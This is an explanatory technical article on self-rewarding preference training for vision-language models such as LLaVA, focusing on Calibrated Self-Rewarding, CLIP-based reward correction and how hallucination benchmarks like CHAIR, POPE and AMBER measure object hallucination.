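# Self-rewarding preference training for vision-language models and its effect on hallucination

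## Object hallucination, preference training and self-judging

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Its best-known fault is object hallucination, which means naming objects that are not in the image. The usual remedy is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked better and one marked worse. In self-rewarding training, the model does the marking itself. It writes several descriptions of an image, scores them, and learns to prefer the ones it scored higher.

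That sounds circular, and to a degree it is. How much harm the circle does depends largely on where the hallucinated objects come from.

### How an image becomes text

LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, has the standard parts in their simplest form. The image first goes through a vision encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with texts. A projection matrix $W$ then maps each vector into the space the language model uses for words:

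$$H_v = W\,g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the encoder, and $H_v$ is the resulting sequence of visual tokens. (A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one.) LLaVA-1.5, the version used in many of this field's experiments, encodes an image as 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. In the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the projection turns each vector into 5,120 numbers. The language model then handles the projected vectors like any other tokens.

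Newer models keep this plan and refine the connector. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL uses a SigLIP-2 encoder and a two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of features into one visual token. It also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The two training methods differ in a way that matters for self-judging. The LLaVA team froze the encoder throughout training and updated only the projection and the language model, whereas the Qwen team trained all the parts together after a first alignment stage. In both designs, the language model cannot recover visual information that the encoder fails to pass on.

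The model then writes one token at a time. For an image $v$, an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$p(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for everything the model has already written. So each new word has the image behind it, and also the instruction and the caption so far. Nothing in the formula forces the image to carry most of the weight.

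### The language prior

The language prior is the model's expectation of what usually appears in such a text, whatever the image shows. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) give a clear example from an older generation of captioning models. One model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture without a fork. A classifier that used only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a language model that used only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Among the captioning models they tested, those that hallucinated more also made errors closer to the language model's predictions.

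One can measure the prior's influence by running the model with and without the image and comparing the next-token probabilities. If they barely differ, the image contributed almost nothing to that word. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) did this for LLaVA's captions of photographs from COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday scenes. As the caption went on, the two predictions grew closer and the number of non-existent objects rose. In their kitchen example, the picture showed a toaster but no fridge, yet the model assigned a high probability to a fridge.

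Several later measurements show the same pattern. In *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that the image's influence on LLaVA-1.5-7B (7 billion parameters) drops sharply after about the first fifth of a caption, and that the hallucination rate was ten times higher in the rest. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), a similar measure of image influence for LLaVA falls from 0.39 in the first half of captions to 0.07 in the second. Across the eight models in *IKOD* (2025), hallucinated objects appear 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones.

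These are correlations, and position in the caption is a confounder. Captions tend to mention large, obvious objects first, so the objects mentioned later would probably be harder to get right even for a model that used the image perfectly. Low image influence is also not necessarily an error. Favero and colleagues point out that "Peanut bu" can be completed without the image.

*Revisit What You See* (2025) tested the image's influence directly by feeding a model its own captions again, once with the visual tokens and once without them. With the tokens, real objects received more probability than hallucinated ones on average (24.5 against 20.2). Without them, hallucinated objects received more (22.7 against 21.8). The image therefore shifted probability toward real objects, but not by enough at the positions where the model had hallucinated. There, the false object received more probability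 even with the image present (36.4 against 32.0).

The objects that the models invent also fit this account. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) counted hallucinations in four models from that year. Roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO, the source of most of the models' training instructions. In pictures that contained a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

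### Counting hallucinated objects

The standard measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues designed. It works on 80 COCO object categories. A script picks the object words out of a caption, maps synonyms to categories ("player" becomes "person"), and checks each one against the objects that human annotators outlined or mentioned for that image. Two rates come out:

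$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Neither CHAIR rate measures what a caption leaves out. Object recall, also called coverage, is the share of the objects in the image that the caption names. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) lists recall beside the two CHAIR rates to catch reductions in hallucination that come with missing content.

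Take an image that holds a dog, a frisbee, a person and a car, and two captions for it.

| The caption names | CHAIRi | Counts towards CHAIRs | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, frisbee, person, bench | 1/4 | yes | 3/4 |
| dog, frisbee | 0 | no | 1/2 |

The second caption scores better on both hallucination measures, although it contains no correct object that the first one lacks. Some papers therefore add the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of named objects that are real) and recall. The first caption has an F1 score of 3/4, and the second has 2/3. Lee (2026) explains in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* that a hallucination rate is the share of mentioned objects that are wrong, so a model can lower it by mentioning fewer objects.

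AMBER, a benchmark by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, reports both sides by design. It has 1,004 images, which the team took from test sets and copyright-free collections to avoid pictures that models had trained on. Annotators listed all visible objects, down to carpets and floors, and also objects that are absent but that a model would be likely to imagine. The prompt is "Describe this image." Four averages over the answers follow:

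- CHAIR, the share of named objects that are not in the image
- Cover, the share of annotated objects that the answer names (AMBER's version of recall)
- Hal, the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object
- Cog, the share of named objects that are on the list of likely imaginings

AMBER's CHAIR is similar to CHAIRi, but AMBER computes the rate for each answer and then averages the rates, while CHAIRi on COCO pools all the mentions before computing one rate. For the two captions in the table, averaging gives 1/8 and pooling gives 1/6. The object lists also differ, so a score on one is a poor predictor of the score on the other.

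Among the nine models in the original test, OpenAI's GPT-4V had both the lowest CHAIR (4.6%) and the highest Cover (67.1%). Qwen-VL had the second-lowest CHAIR (5.5%) but the lowest Cover (49.4%), so the two models look nearly equal on CHAIR alone.

POPE takes another route. Li and colleagues had noticed that CHAIR shifts with the wording of the prompt: LLaVA's CHAIRi went from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for a "brief description" in place of a "short caption". So they dropped captions and asked yes/no questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Half of the questions concern objects that are present and half concern objects that are absent. The absent ones come from three kinds of draw:

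- random, from all objects not in the image
- popular, from the most frequent objects in the dataset
- adversarial, from the objects that most often appear together with what the image does contain

For the dog and the frisbee, "Is there a bench?" would make a plausible adversarial question. Early models did very badly on these yes/no tests. LLaVA answered yes to 95% of the random questions and was right on 54%, barely better than chance. AMBER also has yes/no questions, including ones about attributes (colour, number, action) and whether two objects touch.

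POPE tests whether a model correctly answers questions about whether a particular object is in an image. It does not test which objects the model mentions unprompted. A model may describe a bench that isn't there in a caption, yet answer no when asked whether the image contains a bench. Much of the hope that models can catch their own hallucinations through self-judging rests on this difference.

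### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For vision-language models, the prompt includes the image. The two captions in the table could form a pair, and the preferred one would depend on the judge, which is the person, model or model prompt used to score the answers. A judge that penalises only false objects picks the second caption, while one that also penalises leaving out the person and car might pick the first.

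Older methods used such pairs to train a separate reward model and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops both steps. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train on the pairs directly by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

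The symbols are:

- $x$: the prompt, here an image with an instruction
- $y_w$ and $y_l$: the better and the worse answer ("win" and "lose")
- $\mathcal{D}$: the set of preference pairs, with $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that the model under training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$: the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference training
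- $\rho(y)$: the log-ratio of the two, positive when training has made answer $y$ more likely than it was under the reference
- $\beta$: a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference
- $\sigma$: the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1

The derivation is short. Suppose every answer has a reward $r(x,y)$, and one wants the model that earns the most reward, minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference. That best model has a known form: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives

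$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can compute in practice. Now comes the useful step. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, sets the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both answers share the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains inside the logarithm is the model's probability for the recorded verdict, and the loss makes those verdicts as probable as it can.

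Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss for any pair is $-\log \tfrac12 \approx 0.693$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the better answer $y_w$ and halves that of the worse answer $y_l$, the argument of $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.139$, and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with larger updates for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

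This formula has no term for whether a caption is true. If the judge wrongly preferred the caption with the bench, DPO would make mentioning the bench more likely, just as it would make mentioning the car more likely after a correct judgment. The loss also applies to whole answers and does not identify which word was wrong, so a single wrong mention also lowers the probability of everything else in the losing caption that the winning one does not share.

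Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a reinforcement learning method that uses numerical rewards instead of preference pairs. The model samples new answers throughout training, in a group for each prompt. Each answer's training signal is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The group average replaces the second network that earlier methods trained.

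### The price of outside judges

People are the obvious judges of a model's answers. For LLaVA-RLHF, the project behind *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers chose the better of two answers about an image. For *RLHF-V* (2023), annotators corrected the hallucinated parts of answers by hand. This work is slow, and the resulting datasets are small, with about 10,000 and 1,400 examples respectively, according to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025). *MM-RLHF* (2025) reached 120,000 examples with more than 50 annotators and eight supporting experts, but its team acknowledges that the cost makes further growth difficult.

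A stronger model can judge the answers instead of people. GPT-4 annotated the 80,000 examples in VLFeedback, according to the survey's table. This scales better, but each judgment still costs money, and the model being trained depends on how well the stronger model spots errors. In the MM-RLHF team's experiments, even GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, was significantly worse than human experts at comparing answers.

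*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) argues that ratings from people or GPT-4 do not reflect the preferences of the model being trained. The model may then tell the two answers in a pair apart so easily that it learns little from them. Having the model sample and rank its own answers avoids this problem. It also costs almost nothing beyond computing time, which is probably the larger part of its appeal.

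### The self-rewarding loop for text

The self-rewarding loop comes from work on text-only language models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) were concerned that the size and quality of human preference data limit the results of training on it, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the model it trains. They had one model, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, both write the answers and judge them.

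1. A model generates new prompts in the style of a few human-written ones.
2. The model under training samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer from 0 to 5. A judge prompt lists five criteria, one point each, and asks for a brief justification before the score. The model does this three times per answer, and the scores are averaged to reduce noise.
4. The highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring answer become a preference pair. Ties drop out.
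5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

Yuan and colleagues still used human data to train the first model, which learned from 3,200 human-written examples and from 1,630 judging examples whose scores had been checked for agreement with human rankings. After that, the model's own judgments determined the preference pairs, with 3,964 pairs in the first round of DPO and 6,942 in the second.

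In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model after the first DPO round beat its predecessor on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%. The next round brought a similar gain. The model's judgments also agreed more closely with human rankings, so the loop does more than optimize against a fixed scorer. But mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has, and they expected the gains to level off.

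### One encoder for writer and judge

When a text-only model judges its own answers, it receives the full question and answer. When the prompt includes an image, this is no longer true, because the model receives the image through a vision encoder. The same network and encoder are used for writing and judging, so an error in the visual tokens can affect both a caption and its score. Both steps also share a language prior, which is the basis of Zhou and colleagues' main objection to using the text-only loop unchanged. They argue that the model's tendency to favour text over the image affects both writing and scoring, so the resulting preferences may not reflect the image.

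How serious this is depends on the kind of error. When the visual tokens contain the evidence but the preceding words outweighed it, a second question asked without the caption can recover the truth. Liu and colleagues, who had measured the drop after the first fifth of a caption, tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They told the model to describe any element of the image in one word or phrase, and recorded the probability it gave to each object that its caption had named. These probabilities separated real objects from hallucinated ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probabilities of the same objects inside the caption scored 0.69. This is good evidence that a model can judge better than it writes, though it comes from one small model, and a judge that scores 0.85 would still accept many false objects.

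In other cases, the encoder's output does not distinguish the bench from a low wall. Rewording the question doesn't help, because the model uses the same image vectors to judge the response as it did to generate it. If training also leaves the encoder frozen, as LLaVA's original recipe did, the problem persists in the next round.

A model can score its own answers in at least five ways:

- Likelihood: the probability the model assigns to its own answer, token by token.
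- Written critique: a judge prompt asks for an assessment in words and then a score.
- Yes/no check: the model answers whether a single sentence or claim is true of the image.
- Agreement between samples: an answer scores higher when other samples for the same prompt match it.
- Answering from its own description: a description scores well if the model can answer questions from that text alone, without the image.

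Likelihood takes the least extra compute, since the model has already calculated the probabilities by the time it finishes the answer. It is also the most susceptible to the language prior. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the logarithm of the answer's probability as the entire reward and describes the effect as reinforcing answers with high internal consistency. But an answer that mentions a fork beside the broccoli can be highly consistent even when the image shows no fork. Some systems therefore correct the model's own score with a visual-grounding signal, a second score that depends on the image, such as the similarity between image and text or the change in an answer when the image is altered.

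## Calibrated Self-Rewarding: the model's own likelihood corrected by image-text similarity

Zhou and colleagues built Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) in response to their objection to the text-only loop. They released it in May 2024, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. CSR uses the model's own likelihood as the self-judgment and corrects it with a CLIP score for how well each sentence matches the image. The loop needs no human labels or stronger model.

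### What CLIP measures

LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder. CLIP also has a text encoder, and each encoder turns its input into a single vector. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well a text fits an image. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher means a better fit.

OpenAI trained CLIP on a huge number of image-caption pairs from the internet. For an image vector $I$ and the vector $T^+$ of its own caption, the loss is

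$$-\log \frac{\exp(I\cdot T^+/\tau)}{\sum_{T}\exp(I\cdot T/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over the right caption and captions from other images. The positive temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. A mirrored term compares one caption with many images. The loss falls as the right caption scores higher relative to the wrong ones.

*A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in CLIP's training. Internet captions are short and noisy, and the wrong captions used in training usually describe completely different pictures. CLIP can tell a dog in a park from a plate of pasta without detecting whether the park has a bench. But CSR uses CLIP to compare sentences about the same picture, which may differ only in whether they mention the bench.

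### From sentences to a preference pair

CSR builds its candidate answers with a sentence-level beam search, which extends several unfinished answers in parallel, one sentence at a time, and keeps some of them at each step.

1. The model writes several candidate sentences for an image and a prompt. The search runs in five groups, with a penalty that pushes the groups apart so that the candidates differ. A sentence may have at most 74 new tokens, because CLIP's text encoder has a length limit.
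2. Each sentence gets a likelihood score and a CLIP score, and CSR combines them.
3. The sentences with the highest and the lowest combined scores go forward, and the model writes the next sentence after each of them.
4. Once the answers are complete, CSR adds up the sentence scores. The answer with the highest total becomes the preferred one of the pair, and the answer with the lowest total becomes the rejected one.
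5. DPO trains the model on the pairs. The next round starts from the new model, with the same images and prompts.

Step 3 extends the worst candidates as well as the best, whereas an ordinary beam search would keep only the best. The pool therefore includes some answers that are bad throughout by CSR's own standard.

The likelihood score of a sentence $s$ with $N$ tokens is the probability of the whole sentence:

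$$R_T(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

where $r_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x$ is the prompt, including the image. The CLIP score is

$$R_I(s) = \max\big(100\cos(F_I(x_v), F_T(s)),\, 0\big)$$

where $F_I(x_v)$ is CLIP's vector for the image and $F_T(s)$ its vector for the sentence. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 mixes the two scores, and the total for an answer $y$ is a sum over its sentences:

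$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)R_T(s), \qquad R(y) = \sum_i R(s_i)$$

Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds of training on LLaVA-1.5, in the 7B and 13B sizes. The roughly 13,000 images and prompts came from the detailed-description and complex-reasoning parts of LLaVA's instruction data. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning took about 3.5 hours for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one, on a single GPU. The DPO loss is standard, except that the reference is the model from the previous round, so the model can drift further from its original state over three rounds than a fixed reference would allow.

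The team also tested their claim that a model learns more from its own mistakes than from someone else's. They had GPT-4 rewrite the preferred answers in 500 samples into wrong ones. The probabilities LLaVA assigned separated GPT-4's wrong answers from the preferred answers more clearly than they separated LLaVA's own rejected answers. This supports the idea that a model's own mistakes are harder to tell from good answers, but it doesn't show that the model learns more from these harder pairs. A pair can also be hard because the two answers are equally good.

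### One pair of sentences in numbers

Take the picture from before, with a dog, a frisbee, a person and a car. Suppose the model has written two candidate sentences of ten tokens each:

- A: "A dog leaps for a frisbee while a person watches."
- B: "A dog leaps for a frisbee next to a bench."

The bench is a hallucination, but parks often have benches, so suppose the model gives B's tokens a typical probability of 0.7 and A's only 0.6. Then $R_T$ is $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$ for B and $0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$ for A. Suppose also that the CLIP cosines are 0.29 for A and 0.27 for B. These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

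| Sentence | $R_T$ | $R_I$ | $R$ as printed, λ = 0.9 | $R$ with $R_I/100$, λ = 0.9 | $R$ with $R_I/100$, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (person) | 0.006 | 29 | 26.101 | 0.262 | 0.034 |
| B (bench) | 0.028 | 27 | 24.303 | 0.246 | 0.052 |

The appendix gives the weight as $\lambda = 0.9$. With the formula as printed, the likelihood score then has little effect. It cannot exceed 1, so it adds at most 0.1 to the total, while the CLIP score reaches the tens. Likelihood could change the order of two sentences only if their cosine similarities to the image differ by less than about 0.001.

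The experiments cannot have used the formula as printed. Zhou and colleagues list average rewards of 0.49 for preferred answers and 0.46 for rejected ones in the first round, whereas the printed formula would give more than 20 for a single sentence. Their results also change considerably with $\lambda$, which would be strange if the CLIP score dominated even at $\lambda = 0.1$. So the code probably rescales at least one of the scores. It may divide $R_I$ by 100, as in the last two columns. The correct sentence then scores highest at $\lambda = 0.9$ because of its CLIP score, and the bench sentence scores highest at $\lambda = 0.1$ because of its likelihood.

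The reward favors answers made of many short sentences, regardless of the image, for two reasons. First, neither score can be negative, so every added sentence raises the total, even a poor one. With the printed scale, five sentences scoring 24 each total 120, while four scoring 27 each total only 108. Second, $R_T$ is a product of probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as a sentence gets longer. Averaging over sentences would remove the first effect, and the small published rewards are equally consistent with an average and a rescaled sum.

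### Fewer hallucinations, mostly without CLIP

Zhou and colleagues compared CSR with the model before CSR training and with a version of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop. They measured CHAIR on 500 COCO images and tested the quality of longer answers on LLaVA-in-the-wild, a set of 60 questions about 24 varied images.

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | POPE accuracy | LLaVA-in-the-wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
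| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.8 | 14.9 | 85.90 | 63.4 |
| + self-rewarding, no CLIP | 24.0 | 6.7 | 86.88 | 61.2 |
| + CSR | 21.0 | 6.0 | 87.01 | 71.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.3 | 14.1 | 85.90 | 70.7 |
| + self-rewarding, no CLIP | 37.0 | 8.8 | 86.58 | 65.6 |
| + CSR | 28.0 | 7.3 | 87.30 | 74.7 |

CSR more than halved the share of captions with a hallucinated object for the 7B model and cut it by about two fifths for the 13B model. It also beat training on RLHF-V's hand-corrected answers, which brought the 7B model's share to 29.7%.

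At 7B, though, the loop without CLIP had already produced 24.8 of the 27.8 points. The remaining 3 points amount to 15 captions out of 500, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The CLIP correction mattered more at 13B, where it accounts for 9 of the 20.3 points, or 45 captions. It also improved longer answers, as measured by LLaVA-in-the-wild. Self-rewarding without CLIP lowered that score at both model sizes, while adding CLIP raised it well above the starting point. The benchmark has only 60 questions, but the direction is the same for both models.

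POPE scores changed by little more than a point in every case. The model got much better at leaving absent objects out of its captions, but it barely improved at answering questions about whether an object is present. That would make sense if most of its caption errors came from the language prior, since it could already answer most of these questions correctly before training.

However, CHAIR rates do not count the objects a caption leaves out. When Lee re-tested the public 7B checkpoint in 2026, CHAIRi fell from 14.39 to 5.49, but object recall also fell, from 80.5 to 66.0.

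In one of the paper's examples, before training, the 13B model described a mother with two girls on a street, surrounded by benches, umbrellas, a clock and a handbag. After three rounds, it described a woman and a child at a zoo, close to a large animal "like a yak or a bison". The second caption gets the main subject right and leaves out almost all of the background objects.

### How much the weight matters

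In the table, CSR and the loop without CLIP differ in more than the CLIP score. In the loop without CLIP, LLaVA sampled two answers and chose the better one in response to a judge prompt. CSR uses likelihood as its self-judgment and searches through many more candidates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the CLIP score.

A cleaner test varies only which scores CSR uses. Zhou and colleagues averaged twelve benchmark scores, each on a 100-point scale, with the CHAIR rates subtracted from 100. For the 7B model, the average was 66.61 before training, 68.46 with the likelihood score alone, 67.49 with the CLIP score alone, and 72.39 with both. For the 13B model, the corresponding averages were 68.08, 68.12, 69.23 and 71.95. Each score alone raised the average only slightly, while using both raised it by much more than the sum of the separate gains.

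They also trained the 7B model with three different weights. Applying their averaging to all the published scores puts the experiments on one scale:

| Version of the 7B model | CHAIRs | Average of 12 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | not listed | 68.46 |
| CSR, λ = 0.1 | 40.8 | 69.31 |
| CSR, λ = 0.5 | 28.2 | 70.77 |
| CSR, λ = 0.9 | 21.0 | 72.09 |
| CLIP alone | not listed | 67.49 |
| Judge prompt, no CLIP | 24.0 | 70.27 |

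(The 72.39 in the ablation matches the average after five rounds. The 72.09 here is the same method after three, so a little of the ablation's gap may come from extra training.)

Within CSR, the CLIP score clearly reduced hallucination: raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.9 halved CHAIRs. The baseline reached 24.0 without any CLIP score. Both results make sense if likelihood is a poor measure of hallucination. A model that compares two finished answers can detect a false object, whereas the likelihood of a sentence is higher when it mentions objects that the language prior expects. Much of CLIP's benefit in CSR would then come from correcting errors that likelihood introduced. Nobody has combined the judge prompt with a CLIP score in this experiment, which would show how much CLIP adds to a better self-judgment.

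The drop from 72.09 to 67.49 at the bottom of the range is harder to explain. Removing the last tenth of weight from the likelihood score erased most of the gain. One guess is that CLIP's score depends little on whether a sentence is fluent or answers the prompt well, so a small weight on likelihood may be enough to keep out sentences that match the image but are otherwise poor.

### Three rounds, and two more

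Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the 7B model's average score rose from 66.61 to 71.02. The second and third rounds raised it to 71.74 and 72.09, and two further rounds added 0.15 each. Just two of the twelve scores in the average, the CHAIR rates, account for more than half of the gain over the first three rounds.

| Round | 7B CHAIRs | 7B length | 13B CHAIRs | 13B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
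| Before | 48.8 | 89.0 | 48.3 | 89.7 |
| 1 | 26.6 | 80.6 | 36.0 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 82.6 | 36.0 | 105.0 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 83.3 | 28.0 | 107.8 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 81.3 | 27.4 | 112.3 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 82.1 | 28.0 | 102.4 |

The 13B model's captions grew by a fifth over three rounds, as one might expect from a total score that favors captions with more sentences. The smaller model's captions became shorter, so this bias cannot fully explain the changes in length. The growth in the 13B model's captions rules out the simplest explanation for the lower CHAIR rates, which is that the captions stop earlier.

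VILA, another open 7B model, benefited less. Its CHAIRs started at 31.0, far better than LLaVA's, and fell to 28.0 after three rounds. Its CHAIRi fell from 8.8 to 7.9 after the first round, then rose to 8.2. VILA's larger gains were in answering questions. On VizWiz, which consists of photographs and questions from blind people, its score rose from 57.8 to 62.7. LLaVA-1.5's large drops in hallucination may therefore be partly due to its weak starting point.

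Zhou and colleagues offer two further signs that the model pays more attention to the image. After training, some visual tokens receive more weight in an attention map for one picture, and CLIP scores rose with each round for both preferred and rejected answers. Neither is strong evidence, because the attention map is a single case and CSR trains the model toward high CLIP scores, so a rise in them shows only that the optimization worked. A measure outside the reward would be needed to show that the model uses the image better.

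The gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers also narrowed, from 0.033 in the first round to about 0.026 in the following ones. The team sees this as a benefit, since the model should learn more from pairs that are harder to distinguish. It could equally mean that the two scores had fewer differences left to detect. The flattening results fit that explanation somewhat better.

### The theorem

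The paper also proves that an image score can help in a much simpler model, where the image, prompt and answer are vectors of continuous numbers. The correct answer is a linear function of the image and prompt plus noise, and the model's answers are normally distributed around its own linear function of the two. The paper assumes unlimited training data. To represent the language prior, it also assumes that the correct answer depends mainly on the image, while the model relies mainly on the prompt.

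Under these conditions, some positive weight on the image score gives the next round's model a lower error than zero weight. The error measures how well one could use the model's answer to predict an outcome tied to the correct answer.

The model's likelihood is highest at its own average answer, so selecting answers by likelihood alone does not move that average. Adding the image-text similarity score shifts the best-scoring answer toward the content of the image, and a larger weight on that score shifts it further. A model that made too little use of the image therefore learns to use more of it, which lowers the error because the correct answer depends mainly on the image.

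The theory section and the method's formula define $\lambda$ in opposite ways. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the image score in the theory section, but leaves only the image score in the method's formula. The proof follows the theory section's convention, so the experiments' value of 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 there.

The theorem guarantees that a helpful weight exists, but it does not specify how large that weight is or whether 0.9 would be too much. It also assumes that CLIP's vectors recover the true content of image and text, apart from noise. This assumption most needs testing, because CSR's performance depends on the quality of the correction.

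### The same encoder with less detail

Zhou and colleagues chose a CLIP model whose vision encoder matches the one in LLaVA. If the encoder produces nearly the same features for a low wall and a bench, the CLIP score will confuse them too. But CLIP does not predict the next word, so a mention of "broccoli" should do less to favor "fork". The CLIP score should therefore catch some errors caused by the language prior but few caused by the vision encoder.

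CLIP judges whether an object is present about as reliably as the model it corrects. Jing and colleagues gave CLIP two sentences of the form "There is a dog in the image", one naming a real object and one an absent object. It scored the true sentence higher in 83.3% of cases with random absent objects, 87.3% with popular ones and 86.0% with adversarial ones. LLaVA-13B answered 91.3%, 88.3% and 84.3% of the corresponding POPE questions correctly. CLIP chose between two sentences while LLaVA answered yes or no, so small differences between their scores mean little. CLIP chose correctly in only 61.6% of cases for attributes and 60.2% for relations between objects, where guessing would give 50%.

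The correction can be less accurate than the model at judging relations between objects. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which contains the same frozen vision encoder. One test used pairs of photographs that differ only in an object's position, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. A model passes if it matches both photographs with the right captions, and guessing would pass 25% of the pairs. LLaVA passed 93.2% and CLIP 1.9%. CLIP was right about half of the time on single photographs, so it must have preferred the same caption for both photographs in nearly every pair. On MMVP, a benchmark of visual details such as orientation and number, LLaVA scored 36% and CLIP 14%.

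This is largely because CLIP's score uses one vector for the whole image, while LLaVA uses all 576 patch vectors from the encoder. When the team retrained LLaVA with only the single vector, its result on the left/right pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. (The 68.9% comes from their own LoRA reproduction, which was weaker than the original LLaVA.) So in CSR, the corrector has less visual detail than the model it corrects. If one candidate sentence puts the dog left of the person and another puts it on the right, LLaVA may well be able to tell which is correct, but the CLIP score has nine tenths of the weight and ranks them almost at random.

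### Negation

CLIP also handles negation poorly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP could choose the correct description of an image from four options. On one of the datasets, CLIP got 82% right when the correct description stated what the image includes, but only 3% when it stated what the image does not include. The paper found that such models give "a dog" and "no dog" almost the same embedding. Making the model seven times larger did not help, and neither did using newer relatives of CLIP such as SigLIP.

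Part of the cause is the training text, since people seldom caption a photograph with what is missing from it. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a count in which at most 0.7% of captions contain a negation. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) report in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that CLIP still typically fails on phrases like "with no logos", although they found a direction in its vector space that is associated with negation and can steer the model along it without retraining. They used vision-language models to grade CLIP, because those models are good at simple yes/no questions about an image. CSR does the reverse, using CLIP to correct the vision-language model.

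Negation probably does little damage for captions of everyday photographs, because most sentences contain none. It would matter more for training on questions such as whether a street is free of cars, where the CLIP score could hardly distinguish a correct answer from its opposite.

### One false noun in a true sentence

A more serious problem for CSR is a sentence that is correct except for one object. OHD-Caps, a benchmark from *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024), tests this case directly. GPT inserted absent objects into correct captions or deleted real ones from them, and CLIP passes if it scores the original caption above every altered version.

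*Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* (Oh and Hwang, 2025) reports that the original CLIP picked the accurate caption for only 22.6% of COCO images and 12.4% of NoCaps images. CLIP tended to pick captions that added objects not in the image. In one example, it preferred a caption that added a car and a chair to a street scene with a lady, two children and a tennis racquet. A corrector with this tendency would sometimes reward the mistake that CSR is meant to remove.

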